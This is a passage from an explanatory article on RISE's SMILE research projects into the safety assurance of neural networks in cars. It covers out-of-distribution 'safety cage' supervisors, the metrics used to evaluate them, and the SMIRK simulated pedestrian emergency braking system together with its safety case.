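# RISE's research on the safety of machine learning in vehicles: the SMILE projects and the SMIRK emergency braking system

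## Why neural networks did not fit car safety standards, and what the first SMILE project found (2016–2018)

SMILE is a series of four Swedish research projects on how a vehicle maker can show that a function built on machine learning is safe. RISE, Sweden's state-owned research institute, has led the series since the first project began in November 2016. Most of the work concerns cameras and the neural networks that interpret their images. Neural networks have become the leading technique for recognising what is in front of a car that brakes by itself, but engineers cannot check them in the ways they check ordinary program code. The best-known product of the series is SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian emergency braking system, which RISE and its partners published with a complete safety case for the machine-learning component. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that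 a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions.

The public money came from Vinnova, Sweden's innovation agency, through FFI, a research programme funded jointly by the Swedish state and the vehicle industry. FFI's activities came to about €100 million a year, about €40 million of it from the state, according to *SMILE* (Englund, Borg and Duran, 2017), the public report on the first project. The name SMILE comes from the capitals in *Safety analysis and verification/validation of MachIne LEarning based systems*, the full title under which Vinnova lists the fourth project. Vinnova's entries for *SMILE*, *SMILE II* and *SMILE III* list those projects' dates and grants, and RISE's pages on *SMILE III* and *SMILE IV* list their partners.

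| Project | Dates | Vinnova funding | Partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMILE (pre-study) | Nov 2016 – Sept 2017 | SEK 0.5 million | RISE, AB Volvo, Volvo Cars, QRTech, Semcon |
| SMILE II | Oct 2017 – Sept 2019 | SEK 4.7 million | RISE (Vinnova names only the coordinator) |
| SMILE III | Apr 2020 – Mar 2022 | SEK 6.1 million | RISE, QRTech, Infotiv, Combitech, ESI Nordics, Semcon |
| SMILE IV | Sept 2023 – Nov 2026 | SEK 7.2 million | RISE, Volvo Group, Dyno Robotics, Infotiv, Halmstad University |

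Vinnova's grant covered about half of the total budget in the third and fourth projects. The first project was small by comparison. It ran for less than a year, and its budget covered reading, discussion and a research plan.

### How a network learns

Programmers used to write image recognition by hand, as rules that anyone could read and dispute. *On Improving Validity of Deep Neural Networks in Safety Critical Applications* (Henriksson, 2020), a thesis by a Semcon engineer who worked alongside SMILE, gives the example of a program that detects lane markings by finding bright colours on the road surface and fitting a curve through them.

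A neural network replaces the rule with a long calculation whose numbers come from data. The pixel values of an image enter a first layer of nodes. Each node multiplies every input x by a weight w, adds up the products and a constant b, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function f, giving the output f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). These outputs feed the next layer, and so on, until the last layer produces a score for each possible answer, such as "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". The weights are arbitrary at first, so the answers are too. Developers then run the network on many images that people have labelled, measure its error with a formula called the loss function, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this until the error stops falling.

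Developers never write down what a pedestrian looks like because, as Henriksson points out, a pedestrian cannot be defined as a function of image pixels. Training instead produces a file of weights that fits the training images well but will give wrong results on some others. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018), the main paper from the first SMILE project, put the number of weights in a leading network at hundreds of millions and stated that no analysis available at the time could establish when such a network would fail.

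### What the standards cover

The main functional safety standard for road vehicles is ISO 26262, which dates from 2011 and deals with hazards caused by malfunctions. Part 6 of the standard covers software, and several of its practices are not meaningful for neural networks.

In code review, a second engineer reads the program and compares it with the requirements. A neural network's code is generic arithmetic that would look much the same whether the network recognised pedestrians or cats. Its behaviour lies in the weights, and a reviewer learns nothing useful from reading them. Structural test coverage is also uninformative. It measures the share of a program's statements and branches that the tests have run, because an untested branch may hide a fault. But a network performs nearly the same arithmetic on every image, so a single photograph can bring coverage close to 100 per cent without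 showing how the network will handle the next one. Testers can still use fault injection, in which they corrupt a value on purpose to see whether the system copes. However, Henriksson (2023) argues in *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* that corrupting one weight among millions gives no indication of robustness, and that nobody can work through all the combinations.

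In *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), Salay and colleagues counted how many of the standard's software techniques are unsuitable for machine learning. According to Henriksson's summary, the software part lists 75 techniques, 34 of them for individual software units, and for functions at the highest risk level, roughly two-thirds of the techniques either do not apply to machine learning or need adapting first.

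The risk levels are called automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) and run from A to D. Engineers list the hazards of a function and rate each one on severity (how badly it could hurt someone), exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (whether the driver could still prevent harm). Suppose a faulty controller brakes hard at motorway speed. The car behind may hit hard, cars spend many hours on motorways, and the driver has almost no time to react, so this hazard belongs at or near level D, which requires the most rigorous development and testing. The same fault at walking pace in an empty car park could cause little more than a jolt, so it may fall below level A, into a class called QM, where the firm's normal quality management is enough.

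The car brakes just as hard if the controller works as designed but its network mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian. ISO 21448, usually known as SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), covers hazards like this, which arise when a system works as built but its perception or design is insufficient. It came out as a preliminary specification in 2019. Engineers who follow it sort driving scenarios by whether they are safe and whether they are known. They search for unknown unsafe scenarios, for instance by analysis and road testing, and then improve the function, restrict its use or add redundancy until the known scenarios are safe. Henriksson counts 103 methods in the standard, 47 for finding weaknesses and foreseeable misuse and 56 for verifying the system and judging the remaining risk.

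SOTIF suits neural networks much better than ISO 26262 does, and RISE came to regard the two as complementary. RISE also criticised the 2019 edition of SOTIF for specifying what engineers should cover but not how. During the first SMILE project, Borg and colleagues knew in 2018 that SOTIF was coming but had not seen its contents.

### Workshops, papers and a survey

The pre-study collected evidence from industry workshops, published research and a questionnaire. RISE met the car and truck makers and their suppliers in six workshops. A joint session with ESPLANADE, another Swedish project on the safety of automated vehicles, drew 30 people from 13 partner organisations.

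Workshop participants kept bringing up robustness. Formally, the term means how far a component keeps functioning correctly under invalid inputs or stressful conditions, but participants tended to use it to mean "something you can trust". The researchers illustrated it with a camera that detects animals on the road. The camera can miss an animal, which risks a collision, or report one that is not there, which risks a sudden stop and a crash from behind. A robust detector would avoid both errors at dusk, in rain and in sun glare. The researchers could not determine from the workshops or the literature how low the error rates would have to be.

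Much depended on training data. Volvo's truck and car engineers mount cameras at different heights, so the participants asked whether a truck maker could reuse images taken from a car or had to collect its own. They also asked how much of the data could come from a simulator. One suggestion was to train first on simulated images, then on public datasets, and last on images from the region where the vehicle would drive. The participants saw that any such scheme needed a way to measure how well the training data matched the planned environment.

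Borg and colleagues also recorded open questions about how to apply ISO 26262. They asked whether a network is a single software unit or a larger component, what accuracy measure belongs in its requirements, and whether testers should treat a threshold on that measure as the target. The standard requires complete test coverage, so they also asked what complete, or even sufficient, coverage of a network would be.

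The most interesting question was whether a misclassification might count as a hardware failure. Hardware parts fail at random, engineers can estimate how often, and ISO 26262 gives target values for the rate. There is no tolerable rate for software faults, which are design mistakes that have to be removed. A network that misses one pedestrian in many thousands looks more like failing hardware than faulty software. But the comparison is shaky, because a network's errors are not random in the way hardware failures are. Given the same difficult image twice, a network will normally make the same mistake twice, and its errors may well cluster in conditions missing from the training data. An average failure rate could therefore look reassuring even if the network missed every pedestrian in a certain kind of light.

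For the literature review, the researchers started with 14 papers and followed their references and the later papers that cited them, a method called snowballing, until they had 64. Of these, 29 appeared between 2002 and 2007, mostly on neural networks in adaptive flight controllers, and 25 between 2013 and 2016, mostly on cars. Aerospace engineers had faced the problem a decade earlier, under safety rules that resemble ISO 26262 in several respects. Borg and colleagues recommended that the car industry learn from them, for example by keeping the training data, the network's architecture and the learning algorithm under the same version control as the rest of the design. None of the solutions in the 64 papers addressed how to write requirements for a learned component or how to combine one with conventional parts.

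Forty-nine practitioners answered the survey in July and August 2017. Twenty worked in the automotive industry and 14 in aerospace. None claimed to be an expert in machine learning, and eight said they knew nothing about it. Robustness was the leading worry, with 29 respondents calling it extremely important (59 per cent of the total, or about 69 per cent of the 42 who rated it). Only ten respondents (20 per cent) thought their organisation was well prepared for a future in which checking safety-critical machine learning is commonplace. Respondents rated simulated test cases the most promising remedy, with 18 choosing "extremely promising" and 12 "moderately promising". They rated probabilistic methods the least promising, although researchers had often written about them. Respondents who knew more about machine learning worried more about the opacity of networks and the number of possible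 inputs, which Borg and colleagues took as a sign that outsiders find these two problems hard to grasp.

These percentages come from only 49 people and cannot be generalised to the industry. The researchers used a convenience sample, recruiting whoever was easy to reach through the project's extended network and LinkedIn groups on safety-critical systems. Researchers can use such a sample to learn whether a concern exists outside the consortium and to find objections they had missed. They cannot use it to calculate a margin of error or estimate what share of vehicle engineers hold a view, because nobody knows how those who answered differ from those who did not. Some respondents may also have met the project's ideas at its later workshops, which makes the survey a weaker independent check on those ideas. The finding that practitioners favoured simulation is therefore suggestive at best, and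 the exact figure of 20 per cent is too uncertain to rely on.

### Adapt the standard or replace it?

In a companion study, *Automotive safety and machine learning*, Henriksson, Borg and Englund (2018) identified three critically needed adaptations to ISO 26262, which Henriksson later described in more detail. The standard needs methods for the training phase that tie what a network learns to the function its designers intended. It also needs sensitivity tests, which add small disturbances to known inputs and check that the output remains acceptable. Finally, it needs stricter design of test cases, because developers often test on data that closely resemble the training data, which gives them false confidence. The study, whose subtitle includes the words "initial results", drew on two interviews and on workshop discussions, so its list is only a set of informed suggestions.

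Researchers disagreed about whether such additions would be enough. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) goes through the software part of ISO 26262 requirement by requirement, adapting each one to supervised learning and proposing new requirements where there are gaps. Borg and colleagues did not believe in quick fixes and thought that new standards were probably needed. The outcome has mostly been between these two positions. ISO 26262 stayed in force for malfunctions, and SOTIF was developed alongside it for the failures that it had never covered.

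### Why the project chose a safety cage

The SMILE partners could not wait for the standards bodies, so they looked for a design that could include a component they could not fully verify. They chose a safety cage, a monitor that checks whether the image entering the neural network looks unfamiliar and, if it does, blocks the network's output. Control then passes to a conventional function without machine learning, which the workshops called a safe track and which might slow or stop the car. Heckemann and colleagues had proposed similar cages for cars in 2011.

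The cage is appealing because ISO 26262 allows ASIL decomposition, in which engineers divide a safety requirement between redundant parts of a system. Englund and colleagues argued that fault prevention cannot remove every error from a network that has to cope with open traffic, so the network cannot meet a demanding safety requirement. They reasoned that the cage could meet it if it were simple and deterministic, because engineers can test a simple program by traditional means and perhaps prove it correct. The network would then need to meet only the ordinary quality rules of class QM. The cage would also collect the images that were hardest for the network, which developers could use for further training.

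Borg and colleagues gave three reasons for going ahead. The workshop participants had strongly encouraged it, the industry already used the concept in physical vehicles, which made a safety case look feasible, and the techniques for detecting novel inputs seemed ready. The third reason was the weakest, because the argument depends on the monitor being much simpler than the network, and it is far from obvious that a simple program can tell an unfamiliar street scene from a familiar one. The monitor cannot simply use the network's own confidence, because a classifier may be confident in the very regions where it had too few training examples, as Varshney and colleagues had shown in work that the SMILE team cited. A cage of this kind also offers no protection when the network misreads a scene that looks ordinary.

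The partners applied to FFI for a second project on 13 June 2017. The application covered the monitor. Englund and colleagues left to SMILE III the design of the safe action, which is what the car should do once the cage rejects an image.

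## The safety cage: detecting images a network was not trained for (2017–2021)

The first project chose the safety cage on paper. SMILE II then had to find out whether any algorithm could reliably tell unfamiliar images from familiar ones, because a neural network gives little warning of its own. An image classifier computes one raw score v for each category it knows, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

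P(category j) = e^(v_j) / (e^(v_1) + e^(v_2) + … + e^(v_N))

The probabilities always add up to 1, and there is no category for "none of these". A network trained on cats, ships and trucks therefore divides all the probability among those three categories, even when the image shows a house number. Raw scores of 8, 2 and 1 give the top category a probability of 99.7 per cent, whatever is in the picture. Engineers call an image unlike the training data an out-of-distribution input.

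### How the cage works

Heckemann and colleagues proposed a cage that separates a valid area of operation, which engineers consider safe, from an invalid area that can lead to hazards. The cage triggers a safe action when the main function is about to leave the valid area.

In SMILE's version for cameras, each image goes to both the neural network and a supervisor, an algorithm that gives the image an anomaly score. A higher score means the image is less like the training data. If the score is below a fixed threshold, the cage passes the network's answer to the rest of the car. Otherwise, the cage discards the answer and the conventional safe track takes over.

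Cristofer Englund of RISE had worked on a similar system for a newspaper printing press in 2007. A neural network controlled the ink feed, and a conventional controller took over when the network's predictions differed too much from the measured result. A car has no such measurement when it has to make a decision, so the supervisor has to rely on the image or the network's response to it.

### Four scoring rules

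The simplest supervisor, which the SMILE papers call Baseline, comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel. Its anomaly score is 1 minus the highest softmax probability. If that probability is 40 per cent, the score is 0.6. If it is 99.7 per cent, the score is 0.003 and the image passes, so Baseline detects unfamiliar images only when the network's highest probability for them is low.

ODIN, by Liang and colleagues, uses the same score after two changes. It divides every raw score by a constant T, the "temperature", before applying softmax, which flattens the probabilities. It also uses the network's gradients to alter the image slightly. This affects the scores of familiar images more than those of unfamiliar ones, which separates the two groups.

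OpenMax, by Bendale and Boult, adds an "unknown unknown" category to the network's known categories. For each known category, it averages the network's output over correctly classified training images and fits a Weibull distribution (a curve often used for extreme values) to the distances from that average. For a new image, it multiplies the raw score of each leading category by a weight ω, which is smaller the further the output lies from that category's average. The total amount removed, the sum of v_i(1 − ω_i), becomes the score of the "unknown unknown" category. OpenMax rejects the image if this category is the most probable or if no known category is probable enough.

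A variational autoencoder is a separate neural network that learns to compress and rebuild training images, and it works without the classifier. It estimates how probable a given image is, and the anomaly score is the negative logarithm of that estimate. SMIRK later used an autoencoder too.

None of the four methods fits the safety argument for the cage very well. Baseline, ODIN and OpenMax all use the output of the network they supervise, so they are hardly independent of it. The autoencoder is independent, but it is also a neural network. The SMILE researchers questioned whether using one neural network to supervise another has any benefit, but noted that redundancy between separately built components is an established safety technique.

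### What moving the threshold does

Suppose a supervisor gives ten normal images the scores 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.60, and five unfamiliar images the scores 0.10, 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90. (These numbers are invented.)

| Threshold | Unfamiliar images missed | Normal images wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.20 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 10 |
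| 0.09 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 10 |

Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the example, the unfamiliar image scores higher in 42 of the 50 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.84. Even with this fairly high AUROC, the cage has to reject half the normal images to catch every unfamiliar one.

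The problem is worse when unfamiliar images are rare. If only one image in a thousand is unfamiliar, a threshold of 0.20 would correctly reject 8 of every 10,000 images and wrongly reject about 3,000. A car that switched to its fallback that often would be useless, and possibly dangerous to the traffic behind it.

### The 2019 evaluation framework

Most researchers had tested their supervisors on data and measures of their own choosing, which made comparison nearly impossible. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*, proposed a common test with four dataset combinations arranged as six cases:

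- handwritten digits as normal images, with characters from other alphabets as outliers
- CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten categories, with pictures from the larger Tiny ImageNet collection as outliers
- simulated motorway driving in sunshine, with fog as the outlier
- the same motorway driving, with city streets as the outlier
- real daytime driving, with night driving as the outlier
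- real daytime driving, with rain as the outlier.

The framework has seven metrics. The results below are for a Baseline supervisor on a VGG16 network, which classified 91.9 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The test mixed 10,000 normal images with 10,000 outliers.

| Metric | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Separation over all thresholds | 0.857 |
| AUPRC | Precision of the rejections over all thresholds | 0.836 |
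| TPR05 | Outliers caught when 5% of normal images are rejected | 28.4% |
| P95 | Share of rejections that are correct when 95% of outliers are caught | 62.3% |
| FNR95 | Outliers missed when 95% of normal images are rejected | 0.22% |
| CBPL | Images still accepted once accuracy is back at its original level | 22.6% |
| CBFAD | Images still accepted once every outlier is caught | 0% |

The supervisor was not nearly ready for use, despite its AUROC of 0.857. When it rejected one normal image in twenty, it missed over 70 per cent of the outliers. To restore the network's original accuracy, it had to reject more than half the normal images. The network made mistakes even on the images with the lowest anomaly scores, so no threshold could have removed all its errors.

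The autoencoder, trained on roughly 8,000 simulated motorway images, scored a perfect AUROC of 1 at detecting both fog and city streets. Here too, the AUROC did not show how the scores differed: those for city streets were much closer to the normal scores than those for fog. The test was also easy, because the foggy images were the normal test images with fog added, and all the images came from one simulator. The paper gave no results for the two cases from real roads.

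Overall accuracy can be just as misleading. In the driving data that *TRIM* (2026) used to test monitors for laser-scanner object detection, 15.25 per cent of the test frames counted as errors. A monitor that never raised an alarm would be right on about 85 per cent of them, so the study reports results for error frames and normal frames separately.

### Do better networks make better supervisors?

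In *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks* (2021), first presented in September 2019, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues studied how a supervisor's performance changes as the network it monitors is trained. They trained VGG16 and the newer DenseNet on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training images). They trained each network once on the original images, once with randomly altered images, and once with altered images and a changing learning rate. After every tenth epoch, they tested how well the Baseline and OpenMax supervisors detected images from Tiny ImageNet.

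AUROC rose almost linearly with accuracy. With Baseline, DenseNet's AUROC was 0.824 at 89.8 per cent accuracy, 0.848 at 93.1 per cent and 0.875 at 94.6 per cent. There were exceptions, such as VGG16, whose most accurate version (92.0 per cent) had a lower AUROC (0.814) than the version at 91.2 per cent (0.845).

Late in training, the supervisors also began to miss more outliers. The researchers attributed this to overfitting, in which a network adapts to peculiarities of its training images and becomes overconfident about images it has never seen. Accuracy on the test images can keep rising as this happens, so a developer who picks the most accurate version may pick one that is harder to supervise. Part of the problem was the data. Tiny ImageNet shares some animals and vehicles with CIFAR-10, so some of the "outliers" were not really unfamiliar.

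The journal paper *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2022; first published in February 2021) reported a later, larger study. It added ODIN, two wide residual networks (WRN-28 and WRN-40) and two more outlier sets, one of photographed house numbers and one of random noise. Each outlier set had 10,000 images. The table gives the AUROC in per cent for ODIN / OpenMax / Baseline, using the most accurate version of each network.

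| Network | Tiny ImageNet | House numbers | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 87.4 / 84.8 / 86.7 | 97.2 / 93.2 / 95.3 | 95.5 / 95.2 / 99.0 |
| VGG16 | 86.5 / 83.5 / 84.9 | 88.2 / 85.4 / 89.3 | 5.5 / 6.0 / 33.0 |
| WRN-28 | 89.1 / 87.5 / 87.6 | 83.5 / 84.4 / 88.8 | 99.8 / 95.6 / 97.7 |
| WRN-40 | 87.8 / 85.4 / 86.5 | 89.4 / 86.5 / 89.5 | 83.5 / 87.5 / 83.8 |

The more elaborate methods were not clearly better than Baseline. OpenMax was at a disadvantage because it was designed for a single threshold rather than a range. With VGG16, all three supervisors did far worse than guessing at detecting noise. The network reacted more strongly to noise than to real photographs, so the supervisors rated the noise as more normal than the normal images. On Tiny ImageNet, catching 95 per cent of the outliers meant wrongly rejecting between 46 and 72 per cent of normal images, depending on the combination.

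The link between accuracy and AUROC held again for Tiny ImageNet. For house numbers, only the worst results improved steadily with accuracy, and for noise there was no clear pattern. Among highly accurate networks, AUROC varied by as much as 10 points on Tiny ImageNet and 20 on house numbers even when accuracy differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Poor tuning might explain this for ODIN and OpenMax, but AUROC also varied for Baseline, which has nothing to tune.

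This instability is probably the most important result for a safety case. Henriksson and colleagues had argued that following SOTIF, the standard on hazards from insufficient perception, should lead an engineer to a safety requirement for a supervisor. Judging by their figures, evidence for that requirement would apply only to one exact set of weights. A manufacturer that retrained its network would have to test the supervisor again, even if accuracy did not visibly change. Henriksson and colleagues also thought that missing few outliers would probably matter more in a safety-critical system than a high AUROC.

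### The demonstrators

SMILE II ended with two demonstrators that took camera images as input. One, called VICTA Lab, showed an end-to-end driving algorithm, in which a neural network turns images directly into driving commands. The other ran two safety cage concepts in Pro-SiVIC, the simulator that had supplied the motorway images. Both ran on a PC with an Nvidia graphics processor, and according to the project's own summary on Vinnova's site, further work was needed to put them on automotive hardware. They therefore don't show that a safety cage could run fast enough for a moving car on its onboard computers. According to the same summary, Volvo, among others, considered the approach promising for an unsolved problem.

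### From small pictures to real streets

Street scenes are larger and far more cluttered than CIFAR-10's tiny images, in which one object fills most of the frame. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) tested a supervisor on real driving images in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, which they presented in July 2023 as part of a project outside the SMILE series. They used three existing networks trained on Cityscapes, a set of mostly German street scenes. These networks assign every pixel to one of 19 categories, such as road or person, and the supervisor can reject individual pixels instead of whole images.

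Its score is the Mahalanobis distance:

MD = √((o − μ) S⁻¹ (o − μ)ᵀ)

Here o is the network's output for the pixel, μ is the average output for correctly classified training pixels of the predicted category, and S is the covariance matrix, which describes how those outputs vary together. Dividing by S gives less weight to deviations in directions where those outputs vary a lot.

The researchers set two trial requirements: a risk of at most 15 per cent and a coverage of at least 50 per cent. Coverage is the share of labelled pixels for which the system still gives an answer. Risk is 1 minus the intersection over union, which is the number of pixels that the prediction and the true label share, divided by the number that either covers. Henriksson thinks safety engineers can use the trade-off between risk and coverage to set requirements for a neural network in terms they already use.

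| Test images | Coverage at 15% risk, three networks | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, new images | 98–99% | All three |
| KITTI-360, Karlsruhe (validation part) | 46%, 86%, 93% | Two of three |
| A2D2, south-east Germany | 0.01%, 0.3%, 43% | None |
| BDD100K, United States | under 1% | None |
| BDD100K, Israel | under 1% | None |

So the supervisor worked on images similar to the training data but failed on less similar ones. On BDD100K, even the best network would have needed a permitted risk of almost 29 per cent to keep half the pixels. The network that did best on Cityscapes was not the best elsewhere, and for one network a stricter threshold sometimes raised the risk, because it removed correct pixels before wrong ones. These results are also optimistic, because the researchers adapted the threshold range to each image, which a car could not do while driving.

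Tests on small benchmarks had already indicated that supervisors are fragile, but the better scores from those tests did not carry over to unfamiliar streets. The datasets also differ in camera angle, image shape and labelling rules, and A2D2 was recorded in Germany, so distance from Germany does not fully explain the results. The earlier experiments used other supervisors and a simpler task, which limits the comparison with them.

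### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods now far outperform ODIN. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Keser, Orhan and colleagues ran ODIN on driving images with unexpected obstacles, inserted objects, fog and rain. It got AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.59, barely better than guessing, while their best alternative got 0.95 to 1.00. That method passes the image through a vision foundation model, a large network trained on very broad image collections, and a second network estimates how probable the resulting features are. When set to reject one normal image in twenty, it caught 84 per cent of the images with real road obstacles. Baseline caught 28 per cent of outliers at the same setting in 2019, though on quite different images.

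The improvement complicates the safety case, because SMILE's argument for redundancy depended on a cage much simpler than the network it guards, and foundation models are complex. Raising a network's score by rejecting images also still means discarding many of them. When Keser and colleagues kept only the most familiar quarter of a set of Indian street images, one network's score for labelling pixels rose from 43.6 to 49.4 per cent.

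A more basic difficulty is that an image's unfamiliarity does not reliably indicate whether the network will get it wrong. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested whether novelty scores could predict when a driving planner would stray more than two metres on average from a human driver's path or cause a collision that the human's path avoided. The AUROC was 0.50 to 0.53, about the level of chance. Novelty scores were better at predicting errors in a network that maps lanes, with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.73. For the planner, a small network that used the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path reached 0.90, but it had to be trained on labelled examples of the planner's failures.

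## SMIRK: building a braking system together with its safety case (2020–2022)

SMILE II had mostly tested supervisors by themselves, on collections of images. In SMILE III, RISE and its partners built a supervisor into SMIRK, a complete braking system with a radar and a camera, and wrote the safety case at the same time.

The team wanted a system that other researchers could inspect. SOTIF did not specify how to produce the evidence for a safety case, and researchers had published only parts of such cases for pedestrian detectors. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues write in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) that they knew of no complete safety case that came with an open system. They built theirs using AMLAS, a University of York method for making safety cases for machine learning components, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous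 Systems (AMLAS)* (2021).

RISE publishes SMIRK's code under an open-source licence but forbids its use in real vehicles. The system runs only in ESI Pro-SiVIC, the simulator used in SMILE II, where it controls the brakes of a virtual Audi A4. Socha, Borg and Henriksson (2022) present the system in *SMIRK* as a test object for research on requirements, testing and verification.

An operational design domain is the set of conditions for which engineers design a system. The team kept SMIRK's very small so that they could finish the safety case:

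- a single-lane asphalt road through green fields, with clear lane markings and a gravel shoulder
- clear daylight, with the sun overhead and no dirt on the sensors
- a top speed of 70 km/h and no other traffic
- at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

The domain officially contains no other objects, but SMIRK must still handle cones, cubes and other simple shapes, which represent everything on a road except pedestrians.

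### From the radar to the brakes

A braking decision takes six steps:

1. The radar detects an object, and SMIRK calculates the time to collision, assuming that the car and the object keep their speed and direction.
2. If the time is under 4 seconds, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to the pedestrian detector, a neural network of a type called YOLOv5.
3. If the detector finds a pedestrian, SMIRK passes the image and the radar data to the safety cage. Otherwise it does nothing.
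4. An autoencoder in the cage checks whether the detected object resembles the training data.
5. A rule engine makes a sanity check, using rules such as "pedestrians do not fly".
6. The cage combines the results. If its confidence is high enough, SMIRK brakes at full power.

The cage acts only after the detector has reported a pedestrian, so it can stop SMIRK from braking but can never make it brake. When the cage rejects an image, the driver stays in control. The first SMILE project had not settled what the "safe action" should be. The choice was easy for SMIRK because it only assists a driver who does the rest of the driving. A car without an attentive driver would need another fallback.

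The time to collision is the distance to the object divided by the closing speed. A car travelling at 70 km/h, or 19.4 metres per second, is 4 seconds from a pedestrian standing in the road when the distance is 19.4 × 4 ≈ 78 metres, close to the 80 metres that appear in most of SMIRK's requirements. If the pedestrian runs towards the car at 4 metres per second, the closing speed rises to 23.4 metres per second and the 4-second distance rises to 94 metres, so the first images of such an encounter fall outside those requirements.

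The 4-second limit comes from PeVi, an earlier pedestrian warning system on which the team modelled SMIRK. Borg and colleagues checked the limit against braking distances. A car that slows by 8 metres per second every second needs about 24 metres to stop from 70 km/h, so a car with SMIRK would stop more than 50 metres short of a standing pedestrian. This wide margin makes collisions easier to avoid, but drivers on a real road would probably not accept such early braking.

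YOLO stands for "You Only Look Once", because the network finds and classifies objects in a single pass. It divides the image into a grid and, for each cell, predicts boxes that might contain an object, each with a confidence score. The algorithm then removes near-duplicate boxes. SMIRK uses a small version with about 7.5 million weights, which the team trained from scratch on simulated images. SMIRK discards any box with a confidence below 0.448, a threshold the developers chose to limit false alarms.

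### The autoencoder

SMIRK's autoencoder compresses a picture by about 97 per cent, to 1,024 numbers, and then tries to rebuild it. An unfamiliar object should come out worse than a familiar one. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error, which measures how far the rebuilt picture differs from the original:

error = (1/n) × Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is a pixel value in the original, x′ᵢ is the corresponding value in the rebuilt picture, and n is the number of values. SMIRK rejects the object if the error exceeds 0.004. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that threshold corresponds to a typical difference of about 6 per cent of the full range between the original and rebuilt values.

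The developers set the threshold so that the autoencoder would reject about as many validation images as there were outliers, a number they knew because they had put the outliers in themselves. The engineers of a real car would not know how often strange objects turn up. The outliers in SMIRK's validation images were also all cylinders.

The team also had to decide which pixels to give the autoencoder. They began with the whole image, which worked well for large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog. But a cone takes up so few pixels that the error hardly changed when one appeared. They then tried three ways of cutting out the detected object, and the best was to stretch the contents of the detector's box to the average proportions of a pedestrian. This made the cage much better at rejecting shapes, but probably worse at detecting that the car had driven into fog.

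At close range, the autoencoder could not reliably distinguish cylinders from pedestrians. Borg and colleagues attributed this to the training data, in which most pedestrians were further away. They compared cut-offs of 10, 20 and 30 metres, within which the cage would be switched off. The autoencoder separated the two very well beyond 30 metres, but a 30-metre cut-off would have left the cage inactive for much of the approach, so they chose 10 metres.

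Another rule partly makes up for this by keeping an object rejected once the cage has rejected it, whatever later images show. The rule is workable because each scenario contains only one object, and it prevents SMIRK from braking for a cone that the cage already rejected at 40 metres. But a single wrong rejection can leave a pedestrian without emergency braking for the rest of the encounter.

### From two hazards to numerical limits

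SMIRK's top-level requirement is that it shall brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. At a hazard workshop, the partners identified two hazards, one for each way of violating this requirement. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian is very likely to die, but the driver can still brake. Ghost braking, in which the car brakes hard with no pedestrian on a collision course, can also be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it.

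The team gave the machine learning component one requirement for each hazard. It must identify pedestrians whenever the radar reports a time to collision under 4 seconds, and it must reject false positives that do not resemble the training data. They then set numerical limits:

| Property | Limit | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified | At least 93% | Within 80 m |
| Pedestrians missed | At most 7% | Within 50 m |
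| False positives per image | At most 0.1% | Within 80 m |
| Repeated misses | No more than one miss in five consecutive images, in 99% of sequences | Within 80 m |
| Position error | At most 50 cm | Within 80 m |
| Processing speed | At least 10 images per second | – |

Further requirements say that the component must work for any upright pose, size and appearance.

The 7 per cent limit applies to misses in single images, not to the share of pedestrians SMIRK may miss altogether. A car at 70 km/h takes about 2.6 seconds to cover 50 metres, and the camera takes about 25 images in that time. Scattered misses among those images would do little harm. The limit on repeated misses addresses the far greater danger of misses in a row.

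The team counted a detection as correct if the intersection over union of the detector's box and the true box was at least 0.5, and as a false positive otherwise. A box around only the upper body of a real pedestrian can therefore be a false positive, even though braking would be the right response. Borg and colleagues found that newcomers had great difficulty with this, and they recommend that companies train their staff in it.

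Most of the limits come from earlier work. The team adapted a list that Gauerhof and colleagues had written in 2020 for pedestrian detection at crossings. They took the figure of 93 per cent from an example in the AMLAS guidance, then checked that SMIRK could achieve it. Nobody derived the limits from an acceptable number of deaths or injuries. Participants in the 2017 workshops had been unable to say how low the error rates must be, and the SMIRK project did not settle the question either.

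### Eight simulated pedestrians

All the training and test images came from scripts run in the Pro-SiVIC simulator. Its catalogue had eight suitable human figures, and the team used each in 616 scenarios with the car standing still. In 560 of these, the figure crossed the road from the left or the right, at one of four speeds, one of seven angles and one of ten distances. In the other 56, it walked or ran along the road, towards the car or away from it. That made 4,928 pedestrian scenarios. Five basic shapes also crossed the road in 20 scenarios each, which added 100 more. The simulator labelled the exact pixels of every pedestrian.

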